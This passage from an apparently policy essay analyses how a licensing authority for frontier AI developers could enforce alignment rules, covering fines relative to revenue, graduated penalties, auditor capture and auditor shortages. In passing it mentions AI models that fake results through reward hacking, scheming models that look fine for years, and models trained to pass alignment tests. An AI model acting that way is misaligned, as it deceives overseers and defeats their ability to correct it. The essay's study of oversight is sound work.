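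The third case is more encouraging for process rules. Fourteen US states required manufacturers to write plans for reducing toxic pollution, but generally didn't require them to carry the plans out. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the laws cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than the others, though the effect faded after about six years. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the drop could reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution.

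A plan probably helped because it made managers look for chemicals they were paying for and throwing away. A duty to look for the causes of reward hacking might help for a similar reason, since customers dislike a model that fakes its results. The duty would do less about a scheming model that works and sells well, because the company would gain nothing from finding the fault.

In all these studies, researchers could later count deaths, injuries or pounds of chemicals, so Ontario could learn that its mandate had done little. An AI authority may never find out which of its alignment rules are useless, because a misaligned model can look fine for years.

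The authority can at least count things like falsified records, planted faults that auditors missed and serious incidents per million tasks. But it will have little data, because there are only a few frontier developers. The California study needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9.4% change.

### How large a penalty has to be

The usual fine in these bills is $1 million a day. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July, which makes the fine about 0.56% of its daily revenue. Axios' newer *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $192 million a day, which makes the fine about 0.52%. Both revenue figures are unaudited and rely on unnamed sources.

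S. 2938 sets a minimum penalty of $1 million, so a court could impose more. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that broke ten duties at once could owe $10 million a day. The July text sets a fine of $10,000 a day for failing to register, which is about five seconds of revenue for OpenAI.

Suppose a new model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue and half of the added revenue would be profit, about $9.6 million a day. Releasing the model 30 days early by skipping a required test would earn the company about $290 million. The fines for those 30 days would total $30 million even if officials were certain to catch the company. If the chance of being caught were only one in four, the fine would have to exceed $38 million a day to make skipping the test unprofitable.

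A fine tied to revenue works better. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue on developers of general-purpose models, which would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI. With the same one-in-four chance of being fined, the expected cost is $525 million, more than the company would gain by skipping the test. However, regulators rarely start with the maximum fine.

Suspending a model can cost the developer much more than a fine. If the model earned half of OpenAI's revenue, a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would cost about $4.3 billion in sales. The bill's fine for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, far less than the $96 million a day the model would bring in. People would therefore probably obey because of the criminal penalty, which is up to 10 years in prison for willful violations.

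Officials may hesitate to suspend a popular model, because customers who did nothing wrong would lose a tool they rely on. Refusing a license for a new model is easier, since customers keep the old one. Refusal also denies the developer exactly what it hoped to gain by cutting corners. In the example above, a 30-day refusal would cost the developer about $290 million.

Revoking a license is the most severe penalty and the one companies are least likely to believe officials will use. If revocation would cost a company $35 billion but officials would impose it in only one case in a thousand, its expected cost is $35 million, about an eighth of the cost of a 30-day refusal that officials impose every time. A license should therefore include several responses, with revocation as the last resort.

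| What the authority finds | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Late or incomplete records | A daily fine set as a share of revenue |
| A failed alignment test that the developer reported promptly | No fine, but no release until the developer has found the cause and passed new tests |
| A hidden result, a falsified log, or training on a withheld test | A fine of up to 3% of yearly revenue, and no new models until auditors have rechecked the old ones |
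| A serious incident with a model in use | Suspension, or a return to an earlier stage |
| Defiance of a suspension, or repeated concealment | Revocation, and prosecution of the people responsible |

The largest fines in the table are for violations an examiner can prove, not for bad alignment scores, which a developer could avoid by training the model to pass the tests.

### Capture

An auditor or regulator is captured when it comes to serve the company it is supposed to check, which can happen without bribery. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. A small nonprofit that depends on two or three AI companies for access could be in a similar position even if it takes no fees. METR has admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected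 some of its drafting.

The FRONTIER Act has some protections, including disclosure of funding for the licensed organizations that assess models and a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office on their independence. But it also makes these organizations immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, since a single claim could bankrupt a nonprofit, but it also removes one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful.

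The Gujarat results suggest a better arrangement. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their training compute, and the authority would assign the auditors, change them every few years and recheck a sample of their work. Industry funding is a problem mainly when companies can choose their auditors. Fees from banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency that examines them, but a bank that gets a bad report can't switch examiners without changing its charter.

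Officials can be captured too, especially if they hope to work for an AI company later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to another site after at most seven years. An AI authority could do the same, and could bar senior staff from joining a licensed developer for a year or two. A strict ban would make hiring harder, because few people with the right skills would take a government job that kept them from working elsewhere in the industry afterward. Publishing the reasons for every approval may work better, since outsiders could then see when officials had ignored an auditor.

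### The shortage of auditors

METR now has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows how few groups can do this work. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have 12 people between them. If six companies each needed 20 qualified people, the industry would need 120, ten times as many. Money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people, since 120 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $60 million a year, less than eight hours of OpenAI's reported revenue.

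Opponents of licensing could fairly argue that a rule nobody is qualified to enforce will produce either long delays or worthless approvals. One reply is that much of the checking doesn't need an alignment researcher. A competent security auditor can test whether an environment is closed, compare fingerprints of training data, and read a day's logs to see what a grader received. The FRONTIER Act lets verification organizations subcontract parts of an assessment while staying responsible for the whole, which would help them assign these checks to security auditors.

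The authority could then save the scarce specialists for designing alignment tests, examining models' internals and judging whether a repair actually fixed the problem. It could also start with the two or three developers whose models are most capable. Auditors could use AI models to read the millions of transcripts, as long as the company under audit did not build those models.
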